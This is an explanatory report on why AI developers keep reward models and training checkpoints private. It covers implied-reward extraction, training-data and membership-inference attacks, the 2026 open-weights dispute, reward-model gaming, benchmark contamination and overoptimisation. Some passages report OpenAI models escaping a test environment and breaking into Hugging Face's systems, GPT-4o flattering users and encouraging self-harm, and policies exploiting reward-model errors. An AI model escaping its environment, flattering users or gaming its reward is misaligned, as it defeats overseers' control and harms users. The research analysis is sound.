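The time needed to raise a policy's average reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the variance of its rewards, raised to the power of −1/3. Suppose one policy writes two kinds of answer equally often and the reward model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so the variance is 0.16. If the same reward model gives another policy's two usual answers 0.52 and 0.50, the variance is 0.0001. The minimum training time is then about 12 times as long for the second policy, other things being equal.

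A reward model that is better than another for training one policy can be worse for training a different policy. For example, two answers, A and B, may both be excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another gives a high score only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first model and may take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. Razin and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so they also tested the idea on real language models.

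In one experiment, researchers trained five reward models to teach the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They varied how many of the training prompts came with comparisons of that policy's own answers. The remaining prompts came with answers that other models had written, taken from UltraFeedback. A public reward model, ArmoRM, judged every comparison in place of humans.

| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
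|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

Although the reward model trained on none of the policy's answers scored other models' writing most accurately, it scored the policy's answers least accurately, and those scores were the closest together. A competitor that used the reward model behind Claude could have the same problem, because Anthropic would have had no reason to train it on the competitor's answers.

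Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. Malik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own training runs. They advise developers to use a reward model built on the same model family as the policy, because results can otherwise be much worse. If OpenAI and Anthropic build their reward models on their own private models, as InstructGPT's developers did, no competitor has a policy from the same family.

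Other developers have found it hard to tell in advance which reward model will work. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) compares Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter reward model with several public ones, including two from NVIDIA, and concludes that a higher benchmark score doesn't reliably lead to a better policy. *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that ArmoRM was impressive on RewardBench but poor in the team's own tests, which were mostly mathematical. The team trained its own reward model from public weights and a public dataset instead. A competitor might therefore have to run an expensive training experiment to find out whether another developer's reward model was useful.

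This weakens the commercial argument but doesn't refute it. Low variance is a problem in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-n sampling, where only the ranking matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. A competitor could still use a mismatched reward model to pick out good answers or clean a dataset. Mismatched reward models can also work in reinforcement learning, as NVIDIA showed by training two Nemotron 3 assistants against generative reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Large generative reward models may transfer between model families more easily than classic ones. If so, their developers have more to lose by publishing them.

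### Whether a company could publish and still compete

*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies would lose little by publishing their reward models. Few competitors have the computing power and experience to train the largest models, and the company would still have its other private data and its business partners. The post adds that an open project might attract mathematicians, doctors and poets, who could judge work that ordinary labelers can't, such as a research-level proof. Their ratings would improve the reward model for everyone, including the company that started the project.

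The point about computing power has weakened since then. Several Chinese developers now train strong models, and Interconnects credits them with excellent systems for reinforcement learning, so they could quickly use a published reward model. They can also make their own graders, as DeepSeek does. A published reward model would probably save them some time and labelling costs, but it wouldn't give them an ability they lack.

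The hope that expert volunteers could help remains largely untested. OpenAssistant's reward model did little better than chance on Meta's helpfulness test, which is discouraging but not decisive, because its volunteers were not selected for expertise.

The LessWrong post also undermines its own case. It argues that reward models are fairly safe to publish because most of an assistant's ability comes from pretraining, but elsewhere it cites InstructGPT's results to stress how much preference tuning improves an assistant. If preference tuning is worth that much to customers, a company has a good reason to keep its reward model from competitors. The post lists as a benefit that publication would cut everyone else's cost of developing a reward model to zero, but a company with a lead would see that as a loss.

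In Interconnects in 2023, Lambert proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company let researchers query a reward model through an interface while keeping the weights private. He argued that the company would benefit because researchers would find weaknesses it could fix. He also thought that reward models carried less intellectual property risk than base models, since people were already using answers from GPT-4 and Claude to train and rank other models.

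The argument that a public reward model would add little to what competitors can already learn from assistants' answers is less convincing than it was. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. If companies can protect their assistants' answers this well, a reward model that anyone could query would add much more to what competitors can get.

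An interface would also leak some of the reward model, because a competitor could collect scores for many answers and train its own model to predict them. NVIDIA trained useful reward models on HelpSteer2, which has only about 21,000 rated answers, so a few tens of thousands of scores could be useful to a competitor. A company could limit the number of queries and check who was asking. It would have to check carefully, because Anthropic reports that fraudulent users most often exploited its education, security research and startup accounts. Still, a leak of this size is much easier to control than a published file, and competition is a weak reason for refusing a few known researchers.

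Competition also doesn't explain well why old reward models remain unpublished. InstructGPT's dates from 2022 and Llama 2's from 2023. Developers can now download many newer ones for free, so publishing the old ones would save a competitor almost nothing. OpenAI and Meta may still use some of the old data, or they may see no benefit in preparing a release, but neither reason depends on a fear of being copied.

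### Who gains by publishing

NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, and demand for them grows when more people train models. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* says the company released a 70-billion-parameter reward model to help others adopt preference tuning and customise their own models. NVIDIA had little to lose by publishing the model, because it was trained only on HelpSteer2, a dataset anyone could already use in the same way.

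OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their assistants, so they can lose customers to a competitor with a better one. Ai2 is a nonprofit and has no comparable business to protect. For a smaller company such as Skywork, a successful reward model brings attention. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1, the highest in the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues published in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both used as judges, scored 79.5 and 76.5. Because Skywork kept the training data private, competitors can use the model but can't easily build the next version.

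## Data leakage, misuse and gaming as reasons for withholding

Skywork could publish its reward model and keep the training data private because nobody can read the data directly from the weights. But weights contain traces of how a developer made them, and two checkpoints of the same model contain clearer traces than one. A developer may therefore have a reason to withhold a checkpoint that has little value by itself. It may also worry that people will misuse a model saved before safety training, or learn to game a published reward model.

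### How two checkpoints reveal a reward

Anyone who has a policy from the end of reinforcement learning, and the model it started from, can estimate the reward behind the training. For a single prompt $x$, the training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now take the ideal policy from Rafailov and colleagues' work on DPO, $\pi^*$, where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one:

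$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression back into the objective leaves two terms:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. At that optimum, the reward equals β times the log ratio of the trained policy to its starting model, plus a constant for each prompt.

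Suppose β is 0.1 and the log ratios for two answers to the same prompt are +3 and −2. Training has made the first answer about 20 times as likely as before and the second about a seventh as likely. The implied rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, each plus the same constant, so they differ by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler would choose the higher-scoring answer with a probability of about 0.62.

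Someone who doesn't know β can still tell which answer had the higher reward, but not how much higher it was. If β were 0.05, the same log ratios would give a gap of 0.25 and a probability of 0.56.

Real training runs satisfy the formula only roughly. Engineers usually stop before the policy reaches the optimum, and work by Razin and colleagues implies that the policy approaches it very slowly on prompts where the scores are close together. The policy never generates most possible answers during training, so their probabilities change only as a side effect. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on ordinary pretraining text during this stage, which shifted probabilities for reasons unrelated to the reward. The derivation doesn't work if a developer sets β to zero.

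For most open-weight families, developers publish the base model and the finished assistant but not the SFT checkpoint between them. The ratio of the two published models' output probabilities reflects the effects of both SFT and the reward. Comparing the assistant with the SFT checkpoint instead would separate these effects. A company that wants to keep its reward model private therefore has a technical reason to withhold the SFT checkpoint too, although publishing it would reveal only an approximation of the reward model.

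### Approximating the fine-tuning data

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for public text that could stand in for a developer's private fine-tuning data, assuming access to the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The idea is plausible because fine-tuning datasets are small compared with the models trained on them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may take up less than 1 gigabyte.

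Fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_f$. For each document in a public collection, the method computes a gradient to find the small step $u$ that training on that document would cause. It then measures how well this step lines up with the whole movement:

$$\text{score} = u \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning moved them by (3, 1). A document with a step of (0.2, 0.1) scores 0.7 because training on it would push the weights in much the same direction, while one with a step of (−0.1, 0.3) scores 0.

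The highest-scoring documents make a poor training set because they tend to resemble one another. On AG News, which involves sorting news articles into four topics, training on them gave 48% accuracy, while training on random documents gave 66%. Morris and colleagues therefore add documents one at a time, choosing each by its effect on the running total. The fine-tuned model supplies the labels. To save computing power, they calculate the steps for the model's last layer only and compress them.

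They tested the method by choosing 1,000 documents from 10,000, training a fresh copy of the starting model on them, and comparing the result with a model trained on the real data. The last two rows of the table use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Test | Random public text | Selected public text | Real fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
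| DBPedia (14 categories), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB film reviews (2 categories), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO web pages, perplexity, 3B model | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| MSMARCO web pages, perplexity, 1B model | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The selected text closed almost two-thirds of the gap between random text and the real data on AG News, but only a third of it on IMDB. Such substitutes could be useful to a competitor, but much less so to someone who wanted to know exactly what a developer had trained on, because the method finds text with a similar effect rather than the original records. However, when Morris and colleagues mixed the real records into the public collection, the selected set became more like the original as their share rose. A developer that took its examples from public sources is therefore more exposed than one that commissioned them.

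These tests were small. The classification model had 355 million parameters, each fine-tuning set had 10,000 short examples, and each run had a single stage. Commercial assistants are trained in several stages on far more data, so the method may not work as well on them.

Morris and colleagues also had no checkpoints from inside the runs, which they regard as a serious disadvantage. They made artificial ones by averaging the starting and final weights in different proportions. Related methods for images work better when they can follow several real checkpoints, so publishing within-run checkpoints would probably make this kind of search more accurate.

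A developer that withholds its SFT checkpoint but publishes its final weights can still expose its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily repeat training examples from SFT and reinforcement learning. A base model trained on the extracted examples recovered a meaningful part of the original assistant's performance. Many of the repetitions were not word for word, and a search for closely matching text would have found about a tenth as much.

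### Detecting individual preference records

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) designed a test for preference data that uses the same ratio as the implied reward. They divide the tuned model's probability for each answer by a reference model's probability, then subtract the losing answer's ratio from the winning answer's. If tuning doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the result is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. For a record the model never trained on, the ratios might be 1.1 and 0.9, giving 0.2.

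Feng and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the winning answers in a set of programming questions.

| What the tester has | AUROC after DPO | AUROC after PPO |
|---|---|---|
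| Tuned model only (several older methods) | 0.54–0.60 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Tuned model and base model | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Tuned model and SFT checkpoint | 0.80 | 0.52 |

For DPO, a second checkpoint makes a large difference, but the base model provides most of the gain. A developer that has published its base model and its assistant therefore reveals little more by adding the SFT checkpoint. A different model can also serve as the reference. Feng and colleagues tested whole records, with both answers, on two models from the OpenLLaMA family. The score was 0.91 to 0.93 with each model's own SFT checkpoint as the reference and 0.86 to 0.88 with the other model.

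Results also depend on the task. On film reviews, where the better answer was the more positive one, the test did little better than chance on the larger models. Mistral's model could tell the better answer from the worse with over 90% accuracy after training on a fifth of the data, so it had evidently learned the general rule, which made memorising particular pairs largely unnecessary.

On whole records from the programming data, the Mistral model's score was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. PPO hides the records because the policy trains on its own answers and learns about the comparisons only through the reward model's scores. The reward model trains on the comparisons directly, so it could be the most revealing file in such a pipeline. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that every score a reward model gives leaks a little information about its preference data, and the leakage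 builds up over many queries. A company that runs the reward model itself can limit the leakage by adding random noise to the scores before using them to select an answer, but it can't make people who download the model do the same.

Training against a correctness check leaves much less evidence of the training data in a model than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared mathematics problems that a model had trained on with similar problems it had not. After SFT, the model's average prediction error on the worked solutions was 0.16 nats (a unit of log probability) lower for the training problems. After reinforcement learning on the same problems, the gap was below 0.01 nats. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training did not reward the model for learning the wording of the solutions. In terms of leakage, checkpoints from this kind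 of training are among the safest to publish.

The harm a successful test could do depends on whose judgements the data contains. The tester must already have the prompt and both answers, so the test can't uncover an unknown conversation. But Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that the choice itself can be sensitive even when all the text is public. Someone's preference between two answers on abortion, for instance, may reveal a political or religious belief. This matters more for a product's users than for paid annotators who follow written instructions. In either case, the tester would still have to connect the record to a person.

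Jiang and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a version of DPO that adds randomness to training so that no single choice has much effect on the result. The method guarantees that reversing one choice changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. If ε is 1, the factor is 2.7, and someone who began with even odds could become at most 73% confident about which answer the person chose. The guarantee weakens when training repeats the data, so three passes at ε = 1 give a total ε of 3 and raise the limit to 95%. Jiang and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with this method without a notable loss of quality. A developer that planned to publish could use such a method from the start, but it can't protect the records behind a model that already exists.

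### Misuse and the 2026 dispute over open weights

Developers teach assistants to refuse dangerous requests mostly late in training. A checkpoint saved before that training will usually refuse less often than the finished model, and a base model has had no such training. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack might therefore prefer either one to the finished model.

A developer can't take back a file that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

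These concerns became a public dispute in the summer of 2026, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" but argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

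OpenAI and Google signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Anthropic did not. OpenAI publishes its own open-weight models and supports them in principle, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

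In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weights models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He worries that developers can't easily monitor open models or add guardrails to them, and can't withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access always favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years.

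Critics suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has said that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from rules that keep out smaller ones. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) argues that Anthropic nominally opposes a ban but seeks to prohibit what makes open models useful. Axios observes that a company's position tends to follow its revenue. These suspicions are a reason to examine the companies' arguments closely, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

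The evidence on cyberattacks is mixed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model it had tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in 2025. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint US and British test in which another Chinese model, Kimi K3, never achieved the most severe kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for security checks. An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

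Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves. A checkpoint that refuses less could be useful to a security team, though its willingness to comply is also what worries Anthropic.

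### How much risk an earlier checkpoint adds

The letter and Amodei's reply are about finished models, and the case against publishing earlier checkpoints is weaker when the developer has already published the final weights. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any open model with enough further training, and that thousands of altered text models are already in circulation. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are. An earlier checkpoint would save them some effort but would not let them do anything new. It would save them even less effort if the developer had also published the base model.

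The case for withholding checkpoints changes if the developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, not just train it to refuse. Casper and colleagues discuss two methods, data filtering and unlearning. Filtering deletes dangerous material before pretraining, so none of the checkpoints contain that knowledge. Unlearning trains the model to lose knowledge it already has. A checkpoint from before unlearning still contains that knowledge, so publishing it would defeat the purpose. Filtering is therefore much more compatible with publishing a full series of checkpoints. However, while filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats in some experiments, one test on gpt-oss found it ineffective.

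Releasing an SFT checkpoint of a closed model would make capable weights for that model public for the first time, so Amodei's objections apply in full. These objections weaken as the checkpoint ages. If open models are 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, a two-year-old checkpoint from a closed company would probably give an attacker nothing better than what is already available. The same can't be assumed for biology, because AISI measured only cyber skills. But it is hard to see how the risk of misuse could justify withholding the InstructGPT checkpoints from 2022.

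Reward models are a smaller concern. A classic one only outputs a number, so it can't write instructions for an attack. Generative reward models can write at length, so a developer should test them for dangerous capabilities as it would an assistant. NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter reward models add little misuse risk because they are based on a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had already published.

### Gaming a public reward model

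A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* worried that people could use a public reward model to work out which wording earns a high score, then use that wording to make dishonest text look good. Similarly, people who know how a search engine ranks pages can write pages that rank highly without being any better. The commenter raised the concern tentatively and gave no example of a reward model being used this way.

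The comparison with search is imperfect because a search engine ranks the web page itself, whereas a reward model scores an assistant's answers. Still, an outside writer could get text to a reward model in a few ways. Developers can use reward models to filter training data, and a company could write product pages that pass the filter. Volunteers could submit slanted answers to an open preference dataset. If an assistant quotes web pages and a reward model picks the best of several drafts, a page written to score well with that model could make the draft that quotes it more likely to be picked.

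Secrecy makes gaming harder, because a writer who can't query the reward model has to guess what it scores highly. But the most persistent exploitation of a reward model's errors comes from the policy in training, because reinforcement learning finds and amplifies them whether or not the weights are public. Outsiders with access could search for the same errors and might report them before they reached a product.

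In reply, a commenter proposed that the developer use two reward models, publishing the one it trains with and keeping the other hidden for testing. If an answer scored highly on the public model but poorly on the hidden one, the developer would know that someone, or the policy itself, had found a flaw.

This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. If both reward models learned from their choices, a fake link would raise both scores and go undetected. The developer would need to pay for a second set of comparisons for the hidden model, ideally from annotators who check facts. It would also have to use the hidden score sparingly, because each time it picks the candidate assistant with the best hidden score, it favours candidates that benefit from the hidden model's errors.

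The proposal would give researchers the reward model they need, the one that shaped the assistant. They would lose only the ability to check the developer's test. A company could undermine the arrangement by publishing a reward model it had never used in training, so it would have to state which assistant the published model had trained, as NVIDIA does for Nemotron 3.

A developer could also delay publishing a reward model until it was no longer in use. Gaming the old scores would not change an assistant whose training was complete. The remaining risk is that a newer reward model trained on some of the same comparisons would share the old one's weaknesses. The developer could test for this before publishing the old one by checking whether bad answers that it scores highly also get high scores from the new one.

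## What outsiders cannot learn about reward models

Most researchers study public reward models as proxies for the private ones used in production. These studies have found several kinds of fault, but they can't show which of those faults a particular company's reward model had, or how much the faults affected its assistant.

### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first standard test for reward models. Researchers had previously checked them against human comparisons left over from training, where disagreement between annotators limited accuracy to between 60% and 70%. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one of which is better for a verifiable reason. One answer might be working code, for example, and the other the same code with a bug. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better answer the higher score,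 so guessing gets 50%. ArmoRM, the best model on the first leaderboard, scored 89.0 overall but only 76.8 on a set of harder chat questions, some of which included a polished answer to the wrong question.

By mid-2025 the best open models scored above 95% on the original RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% on those. One part tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, and 14 of the 21 leading models got fewer than half of these items right. Another part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong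 one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, had each of 113 reward models pick the best, and compared the results with those scores. The correlation was high, at 0.87.

Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 checkpoint with PPO against 17 reward models. The checkpoint began with an average test score of 54.1, and Ai2's DPO version of it scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the checkpoint to about the DPO level, as long as they came from the same model family and had trained on similar prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models from other starting points barely helped.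 If a company published only its reward model's benchmark score, outsiders would therefore learn little about how the reward model had affected the company's assistant.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang argues that even the rankings are no longer reliable, because the benchmarks' questions and answers are public and developers can train on them. He tested this on 154 questions from the JudgeBench benchmark. Each question ends with an instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. When Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, the accuracy of Skywork's flagship model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a loss of 21 questions. Four other Skywork models lost between seven and nine questions each. One of them, trained on less data, had scored lower than the flagship but now scored higher.

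This is good evidence that the flagship relied on one benchmark's quirks, but "dead" is too strong, given how well RewardBench 2 predicts success at picking answers. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less well for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, perhaps because those developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. Wang proposes benchmarks with secret test data and warns that developers now benefit from hiding their training data, since nobody can check whether it contains the test questions.

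### Scoring every possible one-word answer

With a reward model's weights, researchers can look for faults that no benchmark covers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten high-ranking open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. This search covers every one-token answer, including those a benchmark's developers did not think to test.

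Two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, scored words quite differently. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its highest scores to variants of "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in the Llama model's case. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words often appear in harmful answers annotators reject, but the models' training data was too poorly documented to confirm this.

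They also compared the models' rankings with people's, using 1.8 million choices that 12,515 users of a website had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.29 between a model and the users and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model ordered about 65% of pairs as the users did, and two models agreed on about 78%. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the average rank across the models was 6,591.

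The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models weren't given, so a model that departs from their ranking is not necessarily at fault. The differences between the models matter more to anyone who wants to use a public model as a proxy for a private one. Ten public models with similar purposes ordered more than a fifth of the pairs differently, on average, so none of them is a safe guide to a private model's values.

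There are too many longer answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues used the models' gradients to search for word sequences with extreme scores. One ungrammatical string about "authentic Love" and a cheerful farewell to a friend scored 9.7 as an answer to a similar question, about twice the score of that model's best single token. This search requires the model's weights. A researcher with only query access could still score every token, using up to 256,000 queries per prompt, but could not compute the gradients.

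Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-word answers provide limited evidence. They also studied the reward models in isolation, so they don't know how much of each bias would carry over to an assistant, whose behavior also depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came largely from the models that the reward models were built on. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. It used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual success and freedom) and communion (love, family and friendship). For models built on Gemma, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. For those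 built on Llama, they included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The base models already differed in the same way before preference training. Christian and colleagues measured this with the implicit reward from DPO, treating Llama as if it were a version of Gemma trained against a reward model. They weighted each log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities, because junk tokens that neither model would write could otherwise have had the most extreme scores. "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a piece of formatting. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to be wider between larger models.

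Next, they trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank over the first four checkpoints and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the difference, but it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. Reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still had a large difference, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

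Production reward models might inherit less than these did, because companies can afford more data. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. But Christian and colleagues trained only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and looked at only two groups of values, so nobody can say how much data a larger model would need. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their base models private, so outsiders can't measure the starting point. Outsiders could directly compare NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 reward models with Qwen3, which they are built on.

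### Whose opinions get high scores

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven open reward models with surveys of people's opinions. One dataset has 493 questions from American surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle scored each multiple-choice answer with each reward model, converted the scores into probabilities, and measured how closely they matched each group's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the reward models.

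The seven models mostly matched the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt barely moved the scores towards that group's opinions. On tests of stereotypes, the models had no common pattern. Some usually gave the highest score to the stereotyped answer, while others usually gave it to the answer that there was not enough information.

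Converting scores to probabilities makes these results harder to interpret. Two answers with scores 0.1 apart become probabilities of 52% and 48%, while a difference of 5 gives 99% and 1%. A reward model whose scores are all close together would therefore match any group with evenly divided opinions. Elle also notes that the main experiments used only one question format, that most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, and that the study did not train any language models against these reward models.

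Faults that appear in many unrelated reward models are the most likely to exist in private ones too. All ten models in the one-word study, for example, gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens much higher ones. It would be much riskier to assume that the reward model behind Claude also scores "freedom" highly, since that depends on its base model and data. The type of grader has also changed. These studies mostly tested models that output a single score, and scoring 256,000 tokens with such a model takes little compute. A generative reward model may write a paragraph of reasoning before every verdict, which would make the same test take far more.

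### Overoptimisation

If a developer optimises too hard against a reward model, the policy's scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's private 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained student reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a student and tracked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored the policy's answers.

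They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The large model's score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α describes the early benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. This β is not the penalty strength from earlier sections, and its value differs between the two methods. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, which is $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n sampling and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at a $d$ of 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400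 answers. At a $d$ of 5, the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger students had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Students trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on quality as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

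Outsiders have reproduced the main result. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used small Pythia models for the policy and the students, and a public reward model trained on human preferences as the standard. With both methods, quality followed trends similar to those at OpenAI. In the best-of-n runs, the researchers had to add noise to 25% of the labels because the effect was otherwise hard to see with the amount of optimisation they could run.

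A public substitute worked here because Gao and colleagues needed the private model only as a consistent standard. They did not measure how well that model represented people's preferences, which they call the main limitation of their work. Their experiment therefore can't show whether OpenAI had optimised InstructGPT so far that people would have preferred an earlier version. To find out, a researcher would need the production reward model, policy checkpoints at several distances from the initial policy, and people to judge the checkpoints' answers. The formulas can't replace this evidence, because α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Gao and colleagues predict that retraining the reward model between rounds would reduce overoptimisation, but they did not test this.

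### Sycophancy and the reward model behind Claude 2

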